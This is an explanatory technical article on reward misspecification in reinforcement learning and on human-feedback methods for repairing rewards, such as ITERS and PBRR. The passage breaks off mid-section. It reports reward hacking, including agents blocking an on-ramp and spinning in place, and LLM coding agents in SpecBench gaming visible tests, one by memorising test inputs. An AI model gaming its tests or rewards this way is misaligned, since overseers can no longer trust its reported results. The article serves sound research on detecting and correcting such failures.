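# Correcting a misspecified reward in reinforcement learning with human feedback on episodes and shared control

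## How a reward goes wrong and what a person can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number calculated from a formula that a designer writes, which might add points for reaching a destination and deduct them for time or fuel. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest, so if the formula leaves something out, the agent may learn behaviour that nobody wanted. A person watching can often spot this quickly. Researchers have built several methods that turn these observations into a training signal, some using the person's judgments of recorded runs and others using moments when the person takes the controls.

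### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state s (such as its position on a map), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run recorded as a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is part of an episode. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

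Most algorithms do not wait for the end of an episode to learn from it. They estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. The network that makes the estimate is the critic. A Q-value must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, an identity known as the Bellman equation, and so the critic can correct itself after every single step:

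Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is how much better or worse the step turned out than the critic's estimate.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, to a goal worth 1, with γ at 0.9, α at 1 and every estimate starting at zero. The first walk changes only the estimate for going forward from C, which becomes 1. On the second walk, the estimate for B rises to 0.9 because the step from B leads to C, which now has a value. On the third, the estimate for A rises to 0.81. Each walk moves value back one square, so a bonus or penalty on one step eventually changes decisions well before that step, whether it comes from the designer's formula or a person's feedback.

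### True, proxy and misspecified rewards

The true reward is the function that would express what the person wants. Nobody has it in writing. What the agent gets is a proxy reward, the designer's stand-in. Almost every proxy is wrong somewhere, so the useful question is when the error matters, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, answer it by comparing policies. Let J(π, R) be the expected return of policy π when the true reward R does the scoring. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the proxy. The proxy is misspecified in a given environment if

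J(π̂, R) < J(π*, R).

By this test, a proxy that doubles every true reward is fine, and so is one whose mistakes never alter the best policy. The same formula can pass in one environment and fail in another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a proxy is misspecified if it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. The looser test has the practical advantage of giving somebody repairing a reward a point at which to stop. Reward hacking is the behaviour that results from a bad proxy, where the agent earns high proxy reward in ways that score badly under the true reward.

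Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the errors into three kinds and illustrate them with traffic control:

- Wrong weights. The designer cares about short commutes and about gentle acceleration, which keeps emissions down, but the proxy counts acceleration too lightly.
- Wrong concept. The designer wants less congestion and measures it by average velocity, where average commute time would have been the better measure.
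- Wrong scope. A city finds it too costly to monitor every road and monitors only the highways, so congestion moves to the local streets.

Pan and colleagues then built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks (highway traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents on them, varying the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell abruptly once the model reached a certain size, which they called a phase transition. In the clearest case, the policy controlled a car waiting to merge onto a highway, and the proxy was average velocity. Smaller networks had the car merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp permanently. Stopping the car raised average velocity because the cars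 on the highway greatly outnumbered it, but it also lengthened the average commute.

A designer can do only so much about this in advance. In the study, hacking occurred even where the proxy and true reward were strongly and positively correlated, so a high correlation on sample runs is weak evidence that a proxy is safe. Extrapolating from smaller agents would also have missed the abrupt cases. But size did not always hurt, and in Riverraid the larger agents mostly did better on the true reward as well as the proxy.

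Those agents were small networks, each trained from scratch on one simulator, and the link between capability and hacking looks different in current systems. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents built on large language models 30 programming tasks. The agents worked towards passing a visible test suite, and a hidden suite tested the same features in combination. All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the two suites, but no model's gap was zero. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Part of that gap may come from inability to build a large program rather than from exploiting the tests, but some of it is certainly exploitation, because one "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

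### The agent that spins

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of a bad reward. An agent on a 5 by 5 grid should walk to a goal. It can step forward or turn 90 degrees clockwise. The proxy reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each forward step and 0 for a turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or the step limit.

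Crossing from one corner to the opposite one takes eight forward steps, so the trip earns −8 + 1 = −7. Turning on the spot until time runs out earns 0, so the agent does that instead.

Spinning is the best policy for this reward, so the training worked correctly. Discounting does not help, because the return of the crossing is negative for every value of γ. Even an agent that starts one square from the goal, facing it, gets a return of only zero. The critic also learns this quickly. Each forward step pulls its estimate for stepping forward below zero while its estimate for turning does not change, so the agent soon has no incentive to step forward.

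Suppose the designer had meant each turn to earn −1 as well. Under this true reward, a crossing with a single turn earns −8, and spinning through a 100-step episode earns −100. The proxy's best policy earns far less than the best achievable policy, which is the definition of misspecification.

In a grid this small, the designer can fix the formula by hand, either by penalizing turns or by raising the bonus at the goal above 8. In real tasks, the designer can't see the whole problem this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications that explain how their rewards were designed. In all eight, researchers tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the same loop of writing a reward, training, watching the result and editing the reward. They suspect that this process is slow and ad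 hoc, and that it requires expertise in reinforcement learning that many domain experts lack.

### Why a verdict is easier than a formula

Watching is the easy step in that loop, because a person can reject a behaviour after seeing it happen. A viewer of the grid who sees four turns in a row knows enough to reject them. Writing a reward is harder because the designer must anticipate whatever behaviour the search might find and give every consideration a relative numerical weight in advance. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose correct reward function is very hard to state, although anybody can tell that it is misbehaving when it accelerates past acceptable limits.

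Judging a task can also be easier than doing it. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a robot may have more joints than any simple interface can control, and that flying a helicopter takes training. But a spectator can still say whether the helicopter flew well or badly without knowing why.

All this assumes that the person can see the harm. In the merging example, someone who watches only the main carriageway sees traffic flowing smoothly and misses the car stuck on the ramp.

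### Feedback that speeds up learning or replaces the reward

People trained agents with feedback long before anyone used it to repair a reward. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), discards the environment's reward. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, such as by pressing a button. A supervised learning model, H(s, a), learns to predict these signals from the state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future approval, because a trainer who approves of an action has presumably already considered where it leads. In Tetris and in Mountain Car, where a car must rock between two hills to gain momentum, TAMER agents learned good behaviour in far fewer episodes than agents learning from the reward alone, because they did not have to wait for a critic to propagate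 value back from later states to earlier ones.

Given enough episodes, though, many of the unaided agents overtook them. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, therefore combined human feedback with the environment's reward. They regarded the feedback as rich but flawed and the reward as "flawless by definition", so they required that feedback leave the optimal policies unchanged in the long run. One version added the predicted approval to the reward, giving R + wH with an adjustable weight w. The other added it to the Q-value only when choosing an action. The version that changed only action choice beat unaided learning whether the trainer started at the beginning, after 20 episodes or after 60. The version that changed the reward helped for a while, but its performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer left and took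 about 100 more to recover.

The requirement makes sense if the reward is right, but it guarantees failure for the spinning agent. A trainer could guide the agent to the goal, but once the trainer stops, w fades, the agent follows the written reward again, and in time it goes back to turning on the spot.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), presented by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), is based on the finding that people grade behaviour against what they have come to expect. Online participants taught a virtual dog to reach a square without crossing forbidden ones, rating each move from −50 to 50. Everyone saw the same mediocre final run. Participants who had previously seen bad behaviour rated its first step +9.8 on average, while those who had seen the same mediocre behaviour rated it −18.3 and those who had seen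 good behaviour rated it −10.8. MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the agent's current policy. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm uses the critic's temporal-difference error to update the policy network, the actor. COACH uses the person's feedback instead. The researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours without any written reward.

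*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods in which human feedback is the only source of the objective from methods in which it supplements an objective given beforehand. Correcting a misspecified reward does not fit neatly into either group. The written reward stays in use, since it may hold most of what the designer knows, but the feedback can override it, and the correction has to last after the person has gone. The formula may look just like R + wH, but the added feedback term must not fade.

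### Four kinds of input

What the person has to supply varies a good deal from method to method.

| Input | What the person does | What the person must know | On the 5 by 5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an episode | Watches a recording and flags the run, or a stretch of it, as unacceptable | What bad behaviour looks like | Flags four turns in a row |
| Comparing two episodes | Watches two recordings and picks the better one | Which run is preferable overall | Picks the run that reaches the goal over the one that spins |
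| Naming a better action | Picks out a state in a recording and says what the agent should have done there | Which actions were available and where they lead | Answers "forward" at the second turn |
| Taking over | Replaces the agent's actions with their own during the episode, then hands control back | How to steer the system, and when it is about to fail | Walks the agent to the goal |

Marking a run as bad requires the least from the person. Gajcin and colleagues' method, ITERS, learns a penalty from these marks. But a mark on a long run does not identify which step was at fault, so the algorithm has to work that out or ask for an explanation. To compare runs, a person only has to rank them and needs no standard for what is acceptable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons to learn a correction term for the written reward. A comparison provides little information when both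 runs are bad in the same way.

Naming an action is more precise, but it assumes that the person knows the right one. Gajcin and colleagues argue that people often don't in tasks with continuous controls, such as driving, where two slightly different speeds look equally good at any one instant and danger shows only in the pattern over many steps.

Taking over demands the most of a person, who must be present, able to steer, and quick. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, human feedback typically lags the event it refers to by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make between 6 and 24 decisions before a person's reaction arrived. But a takeover can keep a car on the road, whereas the other inputs all come after the fact, when the car in the recording has already left it.

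## Marking bad episodes and learning a penalty from them

ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping) turns a person's marks on recorded episodes into a penalty and adds it to the written reward, which otherwise stays the same. Gajcin and colleagues designed it for cases where the person's judgment of a behavior differs from the written reward's score for it, as with the spinning agent.

### From a mark to a penalty

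ITERS works in rounds:

1. The agent trains for a fixed number of steps, 20,000 in the grid and 10,000 in the other two tasks. In the first round it has only the written reward.
2. The partly trained agent plays some episodes, and the person watches the ten with the highest return under the current reward.
3. The person marks where bad behaviour starts and ends. A mark covers at most five or seven steps, depending on the task.
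4. The person can explain what was wrong with the marked stretch.
5. The program generates 10,000 variants of the stretch. It keeps whatever the explanation names and randomises the rest.
6. A neural network learns from the variants to predict how often the person has marked a given stretch.
7. The prediction, multiplied by a weight λ, changes the reward for the next round.

The process stops when the person is satisfied or the rounds run out. Showing the best-scoring episodes makes sense because reward hacking scores well, but the person won't see bad behaviour that appears only in episodes with middling scores.

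The explanation attached to a mark determines how ITERS generalises from it. Someone who objects to a car speeding up can name a state feature, its speed. ITERS then generates examples that keep the feature's values fixed, apart from slight noise if the feature is continuous. If the car weaves between lanes, they can point to the steering actions, and ITERS keeps those actions and randomises the states around them. For more complicated complaints, ITERS accepts a short rule, such as "more than so many changes of speed in this stretch", and generates random stretches from scratch that satisfy the rule. One mark on four turns in a corner of the grid therefore becomes 10,000 examples of four turns in random places, from which the network can learn that the place is irrelevant.

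The network also needs examples of unmarked behaviour, so ITERS records episodes from an agent fully trained on the written reward and labels them zero. The first mark on a pattern gives its variants a label of 1, and each later mark adds 1. To decide whether two stretches show the same pattern, the program compares only the elements given as important in the explanation. In the grid, the recordings labelled zero presumably show a lot of spinning, but the first mark on spinning raises their labels too.

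Because the penalty grows with the number of marks, the person never has to say how bad a behaviour is. If the penalty is too small, the behaviour keeps appearing among the ten best episodes, and the person marks it again, which increases the penalty. Repeated marking thus sets the relative weights that a designer finds hard to choose in advance.

Written as a penalty, the corrected reward at step t is

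r_t = R_env(s_t, a_t) − λ R_s(the most recent steps),

where R_env is the written reward and R_s is the predicted number of marks. Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign in front of λ. Taken literally, with positive counts and a positive λ, that would pay the agent for spinning. But their text describes a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so the term has to lower the reward.

### Two marks for the spinning agent

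Spinning earns 0 under the written reward, while crossing the grid from corner to corner earns −7. Gajcin and colleagues do not state how long an episode lasts, so we assume 50 steps. We also assume no discounting, a λ of 0.1 and a network that predicts the marks perfectly.

After one mark, every step that completes a run of four turns gets a penalty of 0.1. The first such step is the fourth, so a spinning agent is penalized on 47 of its 50 steps and loses 4.7 in total. This is still better than −7, so the agent keeps spinning. A second mark doubles the total penalty to 9.4, which makes the crossing better. The agent could avoid the penalty by stepping forward after every third turn, but in 50 steps this would take 12 forward steps, more than the walk to the goal.

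The result depends on the assumed episode length and the starting square. In a 100-step episode, a single mark would carry a penalty of 9.7, which would be enough. From five or fewer steps away, the walk earns −4 or better, so one mark is enough even in a 50-step episode.

### Why the penalty has to change the best policy

Adding extra rewards to guide an agent is known as reward shaping, and the usual worry is that it will change what the agent ends up doing. If a designer pays an agent for every step towards the goal and charges nothing for steps away from it, the agent can earn a living by pacing back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential Φ(s), a number attached to each state, such as the negative of the distance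 to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition may make the agent settle on a worse policy.

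Because of this guarantee, potential-based shaping cannot correct the spinning agent. Four turns return the agent to the same square and orientation, so without discounting, the potential differences over the circle sum to zero for any Φ. ITERS penalizes the circle itself, which is necessary because spinning is the best policy under the written reward.

However, ITERS has no comparable protection against the person's mistakes. A wrong mark can turn a good policy into a bad one, and the learned penalty remains in the reward after the person has left.

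### Three tasks with a simulated user

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS in three environments, each with an objective missing from the written reward. A program simulated the user and marked any displayed stretch of behavior that met a fixed condition. In the grid environment, it marked at most one stretch per round.

| Task | Missing from the written reward | What the simulated user marks | Explanation | Best λ | Average number of marks |
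|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | The four turning actions | 0.1 | 3 in 50 rounds |
| Inventory | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | A rule: number of orders above five | 0.5 | 4.34 in 30 rounds |
| Highway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | A feature: the car's sideways position | 2 | 123.33 in 50 rounds |

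In the inventory task, the agent buys stock every day for two weeks and sells it to meet random demand. In the highway task, it drives among other cars on a four-lane highway and tries to keep a safe speed without crashing.

Gajcin and colleagues compared ITERS with an expert agent trained on the true reward, which ITERS never used. With the best λ, ITERS matched the expert's true reward in the grid and inventory tasks. On the highway, the researchers compared the number of lane changes instead, explaining that reward normalisation left only a small difference in overall performance between agents trained on the different rewards. ITERS reduced lane changes to the expert's level. This shows that marks can suppress a particular habit, but it is weaker evidence that the car drives better overall.

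A poor choice of λ could make the result worse. In the grid, penalties with λ at 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak for the agent to reach expert performance within 50 rounds. By the arithmetic above, three marks should have been enough at 0.05, so real training is evidently slower than in the idealised calculation. A value of 0.2 also did worse than 0.1, and Gajcin and colleagues suspect that a strong penalty affects every action and discourages good behaviour along with bad.

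The agent's limited view may add to this problem. It observes its position, its orientation and the goal, but not how many turns it has just made. The same turn in the same state sometimes draws a large penalty and sometimes none, so the critic can only learn an average. The critic then undervalues a turn that the agent needs in order to face the goal, and a larger λ increases this error.

In the inventory task, 0.5, the largest value tried, worked fastest. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 also worked, but more slowly, and 0.01 fell short. On the highway, only a value of 2 worked. Values of 0.5 and 1 were not enough, and a setting that was too strong for the grid was far too weak here.

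### Why the highway took 123 marks

Gajcin and colleagues attribute the high number to the many different ways a car can change lanes too often, and to the continuous state space, which makes it harder to generalise from one example to the next. A rough count supports the first point. There is one way to make four turns in a row and there are eight ways to order on six or seven days out of seven, but there are 90 ways for five successive positions on a four-lane road to include three or more lane changes, even ignoring exact positions within a lane.

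The type of explanation probably mattered as well. In the inventory task, the rule covered all eight patterns, so a single mark could cover everything the user objected to. In the highway task, the simulated user named only the car's sideways position. The variants of each mark kept that sequence of positions almost unchanged and randomised everything else, so a mark on one zigzag gave little information about a different one. ITERS could have accepted a rule that counted lane changes, which might have greatly reduced the number of marks needed. Because each task had its own type of explanation, the experiments cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the difficulty of the task.

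Counting only the marks also underestimates the work, because a person would have to watch every episode, even when there was nothing to mark. At ten episodes per round, 50 rounds come to 500 episodes.

The evidence also has more basic gaps. The simulated user never overlooked a bad stretch it was shown and never gave a wrong explanation. Each setting had only three random seeds. Gajcin and colleagues compared ITERS with no rival method because, they said, earlier methods assume feedback compatible with the written reward. They tuned λ by hand, using the true reward to see which value worked best. A real user would have to judge from the recordings, which brings back some of the trial and error that ITERS was meant to remove, although the user would adjust one number instead of a whole formula. The method also needs tasks that divide into episodes, so a controller that runs without a break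 would need another way to choose what to show.

### Explanations in related methods

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presented EXPAND, the method from which ITERS took the idea of multiplying feedback. In EXPAND, a human trainer judges single actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the parts of the screen that matter. The program then makes copies of the image, blurs everything outside the boxes to varying degrees, and applies the same judgment to each copy. Training pushes the critic to rank an action first if the trainer called it good, and to put its Q-value below that of the best alternative if the trainer called it bad. The critic must also give similar Q-values to the original image and its blurred copies.

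With simulated trainers, EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy in a taxi game and in Pong from 35% fewer samples of experience and feedback. Adding copies of the images that were blurred or cropped without regard to the explanation did not help, and in some tasks it hurt performance. The benefit therefore came from knowing which parts of the image to leave unchanged.

Guan and colleagues also tested EXPAND with human trainers on the driving game Enduro. An object detector outlined the cars and lanes automatically, so trainers only had to deselect what was irrelevant. In at most 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgments with explanations, about a sixth fewer than the 2,405 they gave without, but the agent still learned much better with them. The test had only three runs per method. The game's own score was also a sound guide to the task, so the trainers were speeding up learning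 rather than correcting a bad reward.

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has the agent, rather than the person, give the explanations. The agent learns a reward from ranked episodes, then shows a tester how much each feature contributes to the reward in a given state. The tester approves the explanation or picks the better of two alternatives. This can expose an error before it causes any bad behaviour. For example, a car that has only encountered dogs accompanied by people may have learned to stop for people with dogs but give no weight to a dog alone. The recorded episodes would not reveal this, because none contains a dog alone, but an explanation showing a low weight on "dog" would.

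In one of Mahmud and colleagues' simulated tasks, the training data contained no lava, and an agent that learned from rankings alone scored −7.72 on average in test environments with lava. Feedback on signed explanations, which give the size of a feature's influence and whether it is good or bad, raised the average to −2.50, the best possible score. In the dog task, feedback on explanations that gave only the size led to a much worse score than no feedback (−15.6, compared with −4.19). Mahmud and colleagues report no tests with human testers.

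Features such as a robot's raw sensor readings can be hard for laypeople to understand, so *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets a supervisor mark only the time steps that mattered to a judgment. This sped up learning in simulated walking tasks, again with a simulated supervisor.

### Can people give the explanations?

Gajcin and colleagues left a user study for future work. Later studies with people have tested explanations for rewards learned from human input, but none included a misspecified hand-written reward that conflicted with that input.

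*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) is closest to ITERS in how it expands feedback into extra training data. People choose the better of two mushrooms and say which features decided their choice, and the program creates new examples by swapping the features they did not mention. It swaps only values that occur in the pair on screen, because a feature that is irrelevant here may still matter elsewhere. ITERS assumes more and randomises such features freely. In a study with 36 participants, choices with these descriptions produced more accurate rewards than choices alone. Participants who described features did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also gave participants the reward function to apply, so nobody had to work out what they themselves wanted.

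ITERS requires people to diagnose a fault by watching, which is a harder test. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 participants guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. The robot's learned reward neglected one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. In one condition the robot first showed the motion it had learned. In another it named the neglected feature. Participants who had watched the motion often focused on the wrong feature, even though they knew all four objectives of the task. When the robot named the feature, most participants focused on it.

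Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, whereas showing the motion worsened it by 0.016. Most of the advantage came from the learning algorithm, which could give the named feature more weight because the person was attending to it. Without that weighting, the same demonstrations worsened the reward by 0.017. Participants found neither condition significantly less work. Five preferred having the feature named, five preferred being shown the motion, and two preferred no guidance. Merker and colleagues made sure the robot always named the right feature, so they did not test what happens when the robot's own diagnosis is wrong.

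People who give feedback in their own words don't have to choose a feature from a list. Participants in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) rated language feedback above plain comparisons on every attribute in the survey. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people corrected a simulated robot arm in five stages. The paper's method, FLEX, had learned the user's reward by the end, while the rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. ITERS may have a similar problem, because it adds new variants to its training data in every round and has no step for withdrawing a mistaken mark.

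## Comparing episodes to repair the written reward

ITERS learns its penalty from marks on single episodes. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, learns its correction term from choices between two episodes.

### From choices to rewards

An algorithm that learns from choices needs a rule that connects them to rewards. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. If r(τ) is the return of episode τ, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

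P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the returns are equal, each episode has a 50% chance of being chosen. An episode whose return is higher by 2 has an 88% chance, and one whose return is higher by 5 has more than a 99% chance. The model therefore allows for mistakes, mostly when the returns are close. Only the difference between returns matters, so adding 100 to every return would not change any prediction.

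To learn a reward, the algorithm works backwards from the recorded choices. It adjusts a neural network to minimise the preference loss, which is the sum of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A choice that the model considered 99% likely adds 0.01 to the loss, and one that it considered 1% likely adds 4.6. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print the loss without its minus sign, but the method only makes sense with it.)

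### The repair loop

In PBRR, the repaired reward for a step from s to s′ is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where g is the correction term, a neural network. Before the first round, the correction is zero. Each round then has four steps:

1. The agent trains on the current repaired reward.
2. The program records k episodes from the trained policy and k from a reference policy.
3. The person compares every episode in the first set with every episode in the second, which makes k² comparisons.
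4. The program fits g afresh to all the comparisons collected so far.

The reference policy is a fixed policy that the designer supplies, such as one trained to imitate a few human drivers. Its episodes provide contrast, because a person choosing between two episodes that both show a blocked on-ramp could not express a preference for merging.

### What the three parts of the loss prevent

Many corrections can explain the same choices. PBRR narrows them down with a loss that has two penalties besides the preference loss:

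L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

Let g(τ) be the total correction over an episode τ. L⁺ is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that the written reward already ranks the way the person does. It discourages needless changes where the written reward seems to be right. L⁻ is the average of g(τ)² over the preferred episodes in the remaining pairs. It discourages the program from fixing a wrong ranking by raising the better episode's score, so that it lowers the worse episode's score instead.

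Suppose the written reward gives 10 to an episode in which a car blocks the ramp and 8 to one in which it merges. The person prefers merging, but the model gives that choice a probability of only σ(8 − 10) = 0.12. Lowering the blocking score by 5 raises the probability to σ(8 − 5) = 0.95, and raising the merging score by 5 gives the same probability, σ(13 − 10) = 0.95. Both corrections reduce the preference loss from 2.13 to 0.05. But L⁻ is 0 for the first and 5² = 25 for the second, so the program lowers the blocking score.

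Suppose the written reward gives 9 to a third behaviour, merging early into a wide gap, which the person has not seen yet.

| Behaviour | Written score | Blocking lowered by 5 | Merging raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the ramp | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Merging like the reference policy | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Merging early into a gap | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After the first correction, the agent's best option is the gap, so the person sees it in the next round. After the second, the agent copies the reference policy and never tries the gap.

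Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a problem with n options in which PBRR finds the best one after a single comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average. They also construct a problem in which PBRR stops improving before it finds the best behaviour. If the best behaviour had a written score of 4, the agent would settle on the gap, because the person would prefer the gap to the reference policy's merging, the written reward would also rank the gap higher, and L⁺ would discourage any further change.

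PBRR therefore works best when the written reward is over-optimistic, meaning that it never scores a step below its true reward. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards of this type. They also gradually weaken the penalties in case the written reward is not over-optimistic. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of comparisons on which the written reward and the person agree, so the person's choices count for more as that number grows.

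### Residual Reward Modeling

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to a reward that exists before training, called the prior. The method, Residual Reward Modeling (RRM), uses the ordinary preference loss and has no reference policy. People compare short segments rather than whole episodes. The program rescales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1 per step, so lowering an episode's score by 5 on this scale would take at least five steps.

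Cao and colleagues tested RRM on eight simulated robot tasks, with a program choosing between segments according to the true reward. In two of the tasks, they also trained agents on the prior alone. These agents succeeded at most 60% of the time, while success with the correction reached 100%. The prior also reduced the effect of wrong choices. When 10% of the choices in a button-pressing task were wrong, RRM with a hand-written prior still succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a method that learned from choices alone. When 15% were wrong, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

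RRM reached 100% even when the researchers reversed the sign of the prior. Cao and colleagues explain that the correction network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn that low values are good. However, the correction is limited in size, so it can reverse the order of two steps only if their prior rewards differ by less than 2.

Cao and colleagues also tested RRM with human choices. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons in a window-opening task, and RRM learned faster and succeeded more often than the method without a prior. However, the screen showed each segment's cumulative reward as a "soft reference". The volunteers may have relied partly on that number, so the test is weak evidence about unaided human judgment.

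### Tests on rewards that lead the agent astray

The priors in Cao and colleagues' main tests mostly guide the agent towards the goal, such as the distance between a robot's hand and the object it should grasp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose harder cases, in which training on the written reward produces very bad behaviour. Three of the four cases come from Pan and colleagues' study, and the fourth is a small grid.

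| Task | What goes wrong with the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | It omits the political cost of lockdowns, so restrictions stay high when infections are low | Imitates governments' real strategies | 6,241 |
| Glucose | It puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple insulin controller | 1,521 |
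| Traffic | It pays for average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato grid | It also pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program made all the choices by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting this many choices from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. A round of the traffic task has 361 comparisons, which pair each of 19 episodes with each of 19 others, so there are only 38 episodes to watch. But at ten seconds per choice, the choosing alone would take an hour, and it would take 17 hours for a round of the pandemic task.

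They compared PBRR with three kinds of alternatives:

- Learning a reward from scratch. An ensemble of five networks learns from choices alone, and the program asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. The candidates include episodes from the reference policy.
- RRM, adapted to compare whole episodes and to use the same policy-training algorithm as PBRR.
- Staying near the reference policy, an approach that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan developed in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). The agent pays a penalty when the situations it gets into differ from those that the reference policy gets into. One version uses the written reward unchanged, one learns a reward from scratch and one learns a correction.

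For the last group, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best form and strength of the penalty, an advantage PBRR did not have.

After two rounds, PBRR achieved a much higher true return than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In Traffic, it only matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in every task, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later increased the number of random seeds from three to nine, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round of every task except Traffic. The Traffic experiment therefore does not show that starting from the written reward reduces the number of comparisons needed.

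### Why the alternatives failed in the tomato grid

The grid is simple enough to show what the other methods learned. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. In many of the first 1,800 comparisons, the preferred episode visited more tomatoes. From these, the method that started from scratch learned to reward being at a tomato, so the agent stayed at one indefinitely. The method's performance rose and fell as it received more comparisons.

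RRM took all its episodes from its current policy, which headed for the sprinkler. The simulated person preferred the episodes that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward around those tomatoes and drew the agent back to the same part of the grid. The agent never explored the top half, so no comparison could show that it was missing tomatoes there.

A reference policy alone did not solve the problem. When PBRR used the ordinary preference loss, the correction raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters, and the agent ignored the others. The "merging raised" column of the ramp example shows the same failure.

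In all four tasks, removing both penalties made PBRR less stable and lowered its true return. Removing only one made a difference in just two tasks: removing L⁺ hurt more in Pandemic, and removing L⁻ hurt more in Glucose. The Glucose result is surprising because L⁻ assumes that the written reward is over-optimistic, and the written reward there violates this assumption by penalizing good care for its cost. RRM with PBRR's loss matched PBRR only in Traffic, with or without the penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the other three tasks, therefore, PBRR needed both its loss and its comparisons with the reference policy.

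### How much can go wrong before PBRR fails?

PBRR did about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a sensible one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues infer that how well the reference policy performs matters less than which states and actions it covers.

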